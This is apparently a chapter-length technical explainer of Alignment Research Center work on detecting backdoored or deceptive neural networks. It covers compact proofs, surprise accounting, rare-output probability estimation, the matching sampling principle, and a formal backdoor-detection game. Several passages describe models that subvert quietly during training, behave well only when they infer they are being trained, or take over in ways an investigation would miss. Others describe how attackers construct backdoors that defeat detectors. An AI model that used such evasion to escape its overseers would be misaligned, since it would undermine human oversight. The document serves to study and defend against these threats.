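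He added that a deceptive model may already have carried out small, invisible acts of subversion during training. Christiano's reply to Varma works only if the decision is constant, or nearly constant, on the trusted set. If the model chose subversion in one trusted case out of 500, replacing its deliberation with "tell the truth" loses 0.2% of the behaviour. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the defender has to discard that sub-explanation, and every remaining one may also cover the betrayal. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.3% would let the defender keep that sub-explanation, but the defender would have to know to raise it, and the rule would then also raise an alarm for every harmless reason with a share of up to 0.3%.

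## From strict proofs to estimates of rare failures

ARC's rule for flagging an input starts from an explanation of how the network behaves on the trusted set. The strictest kind of explanation is a proof, and if people could find short proofs about real networks, nobody would need a weaker standard. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project funded by ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for proofs about a network small enough that they could also check every possible input.

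### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its single attention layer combines its inputs by taking a weighted average. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy. They then tried to prove, for each copy, that its accuracy is at least some number $b$.

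Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and computes $b$, and a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument is the same for every copy, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The simplest program tries all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ inputs. It finds the accuracy exactly but takes about $2^{47}$ operations, and each extra number in the input would multiply the cases by 64. To reduce the computation, the researchers worked out how the network performs the task. The network gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weight. Given 10, 12, 40 and 41, it puts about 77% of its weight on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40.

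Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that handles certain simple inputs correctly must also handle mixtures of them. Each simple input contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A program that checks only these inputs has on the order of 64³ cases and needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Even shorter proofs, called sub-cubic, group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the whole group.

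| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, approximate attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts how many numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. The last row omits a refinement that limits how far a proof combines worst cases that cannot occur together. Across 102 proof strategies, the shorter proofs used more understanding of the network and gave looser bounds. The bounds also depended on how well that understanding fitted the network. One group of proofs replaces the table of attention scores with its single dominant pattern.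 Among proofs of the same length in that group, the bounds were tighter for copies of the network whose tables came closer to having only that pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging accounts of how networks work, treats this as a general test, in which one turns any such account into a proof and sees how tight and how short the proof is.

Even a tight bound on average accuracy does little to rule out backdoors, because a backdoor may cause an error on only one input. A guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

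### Why ARC doesn't expect proofs to scale

The parts of the network that nobody understands loosen the bounds. Replacing the table of attention scores with its dominant pattern causes only a small error. But the table is a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

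A sum shows the same effect. If a calculation contains 1,000 errors of size 0.01, the total error could be as large as 10. If their signs are random, it will typically be about 0.3. To use the smaller figure, a proof must establish that the errors mostly cancel, and there may be no short explanation of why they do.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the compact-proofs paper, gives this as ARC's main reason for abandoning strict proofs as a long-term goal. A proof has to cover every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with its behaviour. More generally, it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. In an image network, a curve-detecting neuron may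 feed another in a later layer. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal.

A heuristic explanation assumes that there is no anti-curve detector until someone finds one. ARC produced such an explanation for the largest-number network. It roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds did. However, the estimate can be wrong without anyone knowing, and an attacker trying to defeat it would build the kind of hidden cancellation that it assumes is absent. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure can replace a worst-case bound.

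### Counting surprise in bits

Whoever searches for explanations also needs a way to compare them. Proofs have a length and a tightness, in different units. ARC's replacement, surprise accounting, measures both in bits, where an event of probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so that a coin landing heads counts as one:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}.$$

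The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves are trees of AND, OR and NOT gates, joined by a final gate. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
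| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip. The final gate is an OR, which gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so noting this gate takes one bit and removes about 149 bits of surprise. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes almost as many bits as it saves. But together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. One of the two halves is therefore always true, which makes the final OR always true.

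This circuit's designer built one half at random, then copied and negated it, and added no other structure. ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a neural network, ARC planned to minimise total surprise by gradient descent while the network trains, so that the explanation would also reflect how training, or an attacker, had shaped the weights.

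### Events too rare to sample

One way to test a heuristic explanation is to use it to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure directly. In low probability estimation, the task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property when inputs are drawn from a precisely specified distribution, even if the property is very rare. The usual method is to run the model on $N$ random inputs and count how often the property occurs. Suppose a failure has a probability of $10^{-7}$ and $N$ is 65,536. The chance of seeing the failure even once is about 0.7%. Otherwise the count is zero, as it almost certainly would be if the probability were $10^{-20}$. If the failure does occur once, the estimate is about 150 times too high.

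*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives several reasons to care about rare failures. A deployed system may process far more inputs than anyone tested, and its inputs may change, particularly if an adversary chooses them. A model might also behave well only while it infers that it is in training. To detect this, one could construct a distribution that gives some small probability to every input the model might receive in deployment, and estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident.

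Their experiment used small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its top prediction for what comes next. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected Spanish words. For each kind, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They had measured these probabilities with $2^{32}$ (about four billion) runs, but gave each estimation method the equivalent of only $2^{16}$.

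Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event requires three particular tokens, each with a probability of 1%, so its true probability is $10^{-6}$. If each token is sampled with a probability of 50% instead, the event occurs in one run out of eight on average. Each occurrence is weighted by $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-6}$, so the average is again $10^{-6}$. The first method looks for tokens that make the event more likely, one position at a time. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can also find combinations, such as two tokens that have to match.

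The other two methods extrapolate from the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the more elaborate of the two, splits the activity on each input into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about four billion artificial cases. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

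Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which in turn beat the bell curve. Of the two, the position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which becomes infinite when $q$ is zero. Many of the methods did return zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, nobody would have those.

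Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the event and returned zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition consistently overestimated the probability. They also tested a new method, which starts from many samples of internal activity and raises a threshold in steps. At each step it discards the samples furthest from producing the target, then copies and varies the rest. If a tenth survive each of seven steps, the estimate is $10^{-7}$. With overestimates and underestimates penalised about equally, this method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much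 more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The 2024 ranking therefore seems to depend partly on the adjustment and the choice of score.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like Quadratic Logit Decomposition even though importance sampling did better in their test. Importance sampling must find an input that causes the event, and that can be impossible. Their example is a model that outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input. No one could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for its probability.

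### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made outperforming random sampling the central goal of its research. *Competing with sampling* explains how ARC would use the resulting estimates. A slow but careful "catastrophe detector" would judge a model's outputs. Developers would then search for distributions of inputs that make catastrophes more likely and train the model to reduce that likelihood. If catastrophes are rare, sampling is too slow for this. But if developers understood the system well enough to know that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, they could estimate the overall probability of $10^{-18}$ with about three million samples. Measuring it directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

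ARC expresses the belief behind this programme as the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be a function with architecture $M$ and parameters $\theta$, which takes two strings of bits, $c$ and $x$, and returns a real number. The principle states that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ such that, for every $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$ of length at most $O(|\theta|)$ such that, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

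1. $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ runs in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$.
2. With $c$ and $x$ uniformly random,
$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\left(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$
3. $\mathbb{G}_M$ is mechanistic.

The first two conditions require the estimator to match the running time and error of a sampler that uses $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. The string $c$, for "context", prevents $\pi$ from simply containing the answer, because $c$ is chosen at random from so many contexts that $\pi$ has no room for all the answers.

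Ordinary sampling would satisfy the first two conditions, so the third is needed to exclude it, but ARC has no formal definition of this third condition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the function's structure. Suppose an explanation suggests that a function of $n$ bits has an average of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because nothing in its explanation links those 100 inputs to the others.

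Under the principle as stated, an explanation only has to exist. In a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", it must also be possible to find the explanation. For every training procedure there must be an explaining procedure that is given the same random choices and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error then has to match that of sampling on average over training runs as well. ARC would consider it a minor drawback if finding the explanation took as long as the training itself.

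### Wide networks with random weights

ARC established a case of the principle for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each layer of these networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to every entry. The task is to estimate a network's average output from its weights when the inputs follow a normal distribution.

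The method refines cumulant propagation, which ARC used in 2022 as its working example of an estimator. Wu and colleagues choose a maximum order $K$ and update all the cumulants up to that order, one layer at a time. A simple rule gives the exact update for the matrix step. For the activation step, they replace the function with a series of polynomials suited to bell curves and drop the higher terms. These terms are small because the covariance between two different neurons is usually only on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a network of width $n$. A neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink as the network widens, so the method treats such cases separately. When the researchers removed this correction and a similar one for odd $K$, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

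They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activations, the method reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, as long as $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. Sampling takes time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$ to reach the same error. The bound is on the error averaged over random weights, so the error can be much larger for some networks.

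In tests on networks of width 256, with both methods using the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions' mean squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. For eight layers, they had a higher error than sampling once $K$ reached 4. ARC says its code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

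The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that it output only whether a value exceeded 3. They then compared the method, at $K = 3$, with about 5,700 random samples. Sampling becomes worse than always guessing zero when the probability drops below about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. At a hundredth of that probability, the method still had a relative error below 30%, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

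In a final experiment, they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running either on any input. At each step, they estimated the average difference between the two and adjusted the smaller network to reduce the estimate. This "mechanistic distillation" worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of compute, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random networks and the smaller network stops being random as it learns.

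### Trained networks and the search for explanations

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects it to be much harder. Low-order cumulants are the important ones in a random network, but training can make particular high-order ones matter, and the estimator would need advice about which to track. If an adversary chose the network, Wu and colleagues think an estimator would probably need access to the process that selected the weights. Someone who downloads a possibly backdoored model will not usually have that access.

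Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, wrote in the comments under *Returning to ARC* that ARC's methods can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He would consider it a huge milestone to explain those in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks for tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

Matolcsi's greatest fear about the agenda was that the search for explanations would have no sensible way to decide what needs explaining. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of the model has to include that as an unexplained fact. If the search allows too many such facts, it could leave "the model behaves nicely when asked to" unexplained as well, but if it allows too few, it may never end. A model might also use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting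 them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better. But a search that rewarded such connections could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't contain, and never find a deceptive plan that the model does contain. Matolcsi called this problem capacity allocation and saw no plan for solving it.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer expects to need anything like capacity allocation to explain what a network computes. A network with a trillion parameters would have a single explanation of about the same size, built up during training, which captures all the structure that training produced. The remaining detail is endless but unimportant, and an estimator would work out as much of it as its computing budget allows when it answers a question. Christiano accepts that someone must still decide which facts, such as Obama's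 surname, to learn from data, and he would prefer the simplest ones. The claim "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts wouldn't adopt it.

This deals fairly well with the gravity example, since the explanation has to capture only what training put into the network. It doesn't provide a way to find the explanation, which Christiano describes in *Returning to ARC* as the riskier of two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid facts that come from data, because any model capable of causing trouble will have learned from real-world data.

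### From an average to a single input

Most of these methods estimate an average over many inputs. Suppose the developers knew that the building-site network uses its ladder-and-crate feature to output "safe" on one photograph in ten million. They could train the network to lower that figure, which might remove the fault before anyone exploits it. But they couldn't tell from the figure whether a particular new photograph triggers the fault.

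If the context $c$ in the matching sampling principle describes the present situation and $x$ covers what remains uncertain, the estimator gives each situation its own probability. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes using an explanation this way to estimate how likely a chess program is to win the current game. The estimate should be lower if the program isn't trying to win. With a more powerful AI, one could estimate how likely it is that an investigation of the present incident would find something horribly wrong. He expects this estimate to rise sharply when the AI starts trying to take over.

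The principle bounds the average error over contexts, so on its own it doesn't guarantee a good answer in the one context that matters. Suppose a backdoor acts in one context in a million, and the estimator returns 0 there when the right answer is 1. That adds only $10^{-6}$ to the average squared error. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an average variance of 0.25, the principle allows an average squared error 25 times that large.

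Christiano also notes an exception to his takeover example, an AI that takes over in a way the investigation wouldn't notice. Catching that would require asking what caused the observations, as in the original problem of the diamond and the cameras.

ARC's current plan is to explain why a model behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train it against those predictions. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Anomaly detection remains a secondary goal. *Competing with sampling* mentions it as one reason to want mechanistic estimates, then turns to beating sampling. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he still believes that explanations will let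 people train models according to the causes of what they observe. He adds that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all.

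## A game that shows when backdoor triggers can be detected

ARC's matching sampling principle limits only an average error. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a game about a single input. An attacker plants a backdoor in a function, and a defender must judge whether a particular input is the trigger. The game doesn't need a definition of a mechanism, because a backdoor here is a difference in output.

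### The moves

The functions in the game give every input a 0 or a 1, such as "unsafe" or "safe". They all belong to a fixed class $\mathcal{F}$, for example all networks of a certain size and shape. A round goes as follows:

1. The defender commits to a detection strategy, and the attacker learns what it is.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
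3. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
4. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
5. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input $x$, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$.
6. The defender accepts or rejects. It should accept the clean pair and reject the backdoored one.

The defender gets a complete description of one of the two functions, and as many random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ as it wants, labelled by that function. It never gets both. If it did, it could run them on the input and see whether they disagreed.

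The backdoored function must be hard to notice in ordinary use. Christiano and colleagues call $f^*$ $\varepsilon$-valid if

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

$f^*$ must give the wrong output on the trigger and match the original on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. A defender who receives an $f^*$ that breaks this rule wins the round automatically. The class $\mathcal{F}$ is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

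Suppose $f$ is the building-site network before anyone added feature B, so it outputs "safe" only when the guard rail is closed. The trigger, drawn at random, is an ordinary photograph of a site with an open rail. The attacker must produce a network of the same size that outputs "safe" for this photograph and almost always agrees with $f$ on other photographs. Because the trigger comes from the same distribution as every other photograph, the defender learns nothing from the picture alone and has to look for evidence in how the network handles it.

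*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which covers watermarks and adversarial attacks, uses a different game, in which the distribution is fixed but the attacker chooses the inputs. Fixing the distribution makes the defender's task easier, while letting the attacker choose the inputs makes it harder, so results about one game don't automatically carry over to the other.

### Why the trigger has to be random

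An attacker who could choose the trigger would usually win. As ARC explains, the attacker would find two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender would be unable to tell which function was the original, since either could be a slight modification of the other.

A random trigger isn't enough if the attacker sees it before choosing $f$. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of indicator functions, each of which outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the others. Suppose the inputs are the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, all equally likely. After seeing $x^*$, the attacker chooses the $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on another random string. The two functions differ on only two strings, so $f^*$ is valid for any $\varepsilon$ of at least $2/1{,}048{,}576$.

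If the coin selects the clean pair, the defender sees a function whose single 1 is at a random string, together with an unrelated random input. If it selects the backdoored pair, what the defender sees has the same distribution, so no strategy can do better than guessing, even though this is about the simplest class of functions there is. The attacker has cheated by starting with a function that already had a backdoor at $x^*$ and removing it.

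In the real game, the attacker has to choose $f$ before the trigger is drawn. Suppose $f$ outputs 1 only on the string $a$. The trigger is almost certainly a different string, so $f$ outputs 0 on it. The backdoored function then has to output 1 on the trigger, and only one function in the class does. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input it receives. This strategy loses only if the randomly drawn string is $a$, which has a probability of about one in a million.

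### The theorem for unlimited computation

In general, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter, or label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that output 1 inside some interval of the number line and 0 outside it has a VC dimension of 2. It can label two points in all four ways, but it can't give three points the labels 1, 0, 1 from left to right. The indicator functions have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on more than one input.

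Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing power, the highest confidence with which $\mathcal{F}$ is $\varepsilon$-defendable is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". A defender can always reach 1/2 by guessing. Their full proof gives explicit constants. With a VC dimension of $d$, there is an attack that holds every defender to $1 - (d-1)\varepsilon/2$, and a defence that achieves at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, as long as these numbers are above 1/2. The defender's confidence therefore approaches certainty exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $1/d$.

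### The attack on a shattered set

The attacker takes a set of $d$ inputs that the class shatters and singles out one of them, $s$. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ gives each of the other $d-1$ inputs a probability of $\varepsilon$ and gives $s$ the remaining probability. For the original function, the attacker labels $s$ with 0 and flips a coin to label each of the others. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a function with these labels.

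If the trigger is one of the $d-1$ inputs, the attacker flips only that input's label. The resulting function is also in the class and differs from the original on an input with probability $\varepsilon$, so it is valid. The original labels were chosen by coin flips, so changing one doesn't alter their distribution. The defender sees a random labelling and an input whether or not the function has a backdoor, and can only guess. If the trigger is $s$, the attacker gives up, and the defender can safely accept.

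For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000{,}000$, the 999 inputs together come up about 0.1% of the time. The defender has to guess when they do, so its chance of winning is at most 99.95%. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000, they come up 99.9% of the time and the defender's chance of winning is barely above 50%.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

A defender given $f^*$ and $x^*$ wants to know what $f$ would have output on $x^*$. The defender estimates this by relearning the function from random examples. Since $f$ and $f^*$ agree almost everywhere, a small sample of $f^*$'s outputs is probably also a sample of $f$'s outputs. The defender uses the sample to predict $f(x^*)$ and compares the prediction with $f^*(x^*)$.

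The proof makes its prediction using a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. The method takes $m-1$ labelled examples and one new input, and lists every labelling of all $m$ inputs that some function in the class could produce. For every pair of labellings that differ on exactly one input, it draws an arrow from one to the other. The known labels leave at most two candidates, which differ only on the new input. If two candidates remain, the method predicts the one the arrow points to, so it errs only when the arrow leads away from the true labelling. In a class of VC dimension $d$, the arrows can be drawn so that at most $d$ lead away from any labelling. Because the new input is equally likely to be any of the $m$, the method errs with probability at most $d/m$. According to *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022), this method is known to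 be optimal for average error, which is the kind of error the proof uses.

One prediction isn't reliable enough, because the sample may include an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. The learner may learn the backdoor from such a contaminated sample. A smaller sample is less likely to be contaminated but gives the learner less information. The table shows this trade-off for $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoored function that differs from the original on one input in a million.

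| Examples per prediction | Chance that the sample is contaminated | Maximum error rate on clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2% | 5% |
| 200,000 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 2,000,000 | 86% | 0.05% |

The defender chooses $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$ (the middle row here), which keeps the chance of contamination below one in five. It then makes $r$ predictions, each from a fresh sample, and rejects the input if more than half of them disagree with the function's output. The samples are contaminated independently, so when $r$ is large, the share of contaminated samples stays close to its average. The probability that this share reaches a quarter is at most $e^{-r/200}$.

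Voting doesn't help in the same way against the learner's own mistakes, because every vote concerns the same input. If that input is hard to predict from any sample, most votes may be wrong. The average error rate still limits how many inputs can be this hard. If predictions from clean samples are wrong at most a share $d/m$ of the time, then at most a share $4d/m$ of inputs can have a quarter or more of their predictions wrong. This step requires the trigger to be random, because an attacker who could choose $x^*$ would choose one of the hard inputs.

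A clean pair causes a false alarm only if more than half of the votes are wrong, which has probability at most $2d/m$. A miss has probability at most $4d/m$, plus the small term for contamination. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so the overall probability of error is at most about $3d/m$.

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $m$ of about 200,000, the limit on the overall error rate is 1.5%, the average of a 1% limit on false alarms and a 2% limit on misses. With 2,000 votes, contamination adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the limit on misses, but the votes require about 400 million labelled examples. In practice the limit on false alarms might matter more than the overall limit, because real triggers would be far rarer than the one input in two used in the game.

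The voting argument comes from work on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training examples. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who knows which input the learner will face and can replace up to a share $\eta$ of its $n$ examples. They split the examples into about $7\eta n$ groups, train on each group separately and take a majority vote. The attacker's replacements can spoil at most about one group in seven. The error is of order $d\eta$, and they prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The attacker in the backdoor game can choose any function in the class, rather than tampering with a fixed list of examples, so Christiano and colleagues had to adapt the proof.

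Without an attacker, far fewer votes are enough. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that a majority vote of three classifiers, each trained on a separate third of the data and making no errors on it, achieves the lowest possible error rate up to a constant factor. Three votes would be too few in the backdoor game, because if each sample has a one-in-five chance of contamination, at least two of the three are contaminated about 10% of the time.

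### Why this gives no bound for a real network

A VC dimension of 1,000 is tiny for a neural network. For networks of simple piecewise-linear units with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$. Ignoring the constants, a network with a million weights and ten layers, which is small by current standards, has a VC dimension of around $10^8$. The guarantee $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ is then better than a coin flip only if the backdoored network differs from the original on fewer than one input in about three billion. Each vote would need more than 600 million examples.

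The prediction method also takes exponential time because it searches through possible ways of drawing the arrows, so nobody could run it on even a small network. A defender would have to use ordinary training instead, which doesn't guarantee an error below $d/m$.

Detection may still work on real networks, because the theorem covers the worst distribution and the worst original function, and the attack that matches it uses inputs with completely random labels. Labels for photographs of building sites have a lot of structure, and networks usually learn such labels from far fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests. ARC notes that the bounds for neural networks are "notoriously weak", and that if learning does better than the bounds in practice, the defence will benefit too, because it works by learning. Measuring that benefit for a particular network would require an experiment.

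### Averaging over nearby functions

Relearning works because, when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, a valid backdoored function has to make an exception that few similar functions in the class make. Relearning produces a more normal function without that exception. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues prove that a second defence also works, which searches for normal functions in the neighbourhood of the given one.

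Let $|h-f|$ be the share of inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ on which $h$ and $f$ disagree. The defender starts with a prior $P$, which assigns a weight to every function in the class. Given a function $f'$, it draws a function $h$ at random with probability

$$Q_{f'}(h) \propto P(h)\, e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

and accepts the input if $h$ and $f'$ agree on it. Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann distribution. The number $m$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With $m$ at a million, a function that differs from $f'$ on one input in a million keeps 37% of its prior weight, and one that differs on one in 100,000 keeps less than 0.005%.

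The neighbourhood has to meet two conditions that pull in opposite directions. It should be small enough that the functions in it are accurate, meaning that they usually agree with $f$. It should also be large enough that it hardly changes when the attacker replaces $f$ with $f^*$. If $f$ and $f^*$ differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the replacement can multiply the probability of any $h$ by at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, wherever the difference lies. Around $f$, functions that get a random trigger wrong have little total probability. Around $f^*$, they can have at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$ times as much. The probability that the defence fails is therefore at most

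$$e^{2m\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q_f}\left[|h-f|\right].$$

A larger $m$ reduces the second factor but increases the first. For a suitable prior, the second factor is of order $(d/m)\log(m/d)$, and setting $m = 1/\varepsilon$ gives a failure probability of order $d\varepsilon\log(1/(d\varepsilon))$. This is only a logarithmic factor worse than the voting defence's bound. In the running example, with $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000{,}000$, the bound at $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ is about 5%, ignoring constants. If $m$ is ten times larger, the first factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so the bound is useless.

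The prior has to suit the class. The defender can sample from one suitable prior by drawing $m$ random inputs, picking at random one of the labellings that the class allows for them, and taking any function with those labels. Christiano and colleagues found it surprising that such a prior works for every $f$, since the attacker may choose a function that the prior gives very little weight. The defender can also check how accurate the neighbourhood of $f'$ is in its own case by measuring how often functions drawn from it disagree with $f'$.

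A closely related method is nearly optimal in a harder version of the poisoning problem, in which no function in the class fits the data perfectly. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that picks a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its error on the training data. The extra error from poisoning is then about $\sqrt{d\eta}$ instead of $d\eta$. If $d\eta$ is 0.001, the extra error rises from about 0.001 to about 0.03. The backdoor game assumes that a perfect fit exists, since $f$ always belongs to the class the defender considers.

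Christiano and colleagues think neighbourhood methods are more likely than relearning to catch real backdoors. These methods need one draw, whereas the voting defence needs many rounds of training. A defender might approximate the neighbourhood by slightly perturbing the network's weights. Keenan and colleagues' 2026 detector also relies on sampling weights. The averaging may also expose a backdoor that was already in $f$, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

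### Efficient learning gives efficient defence

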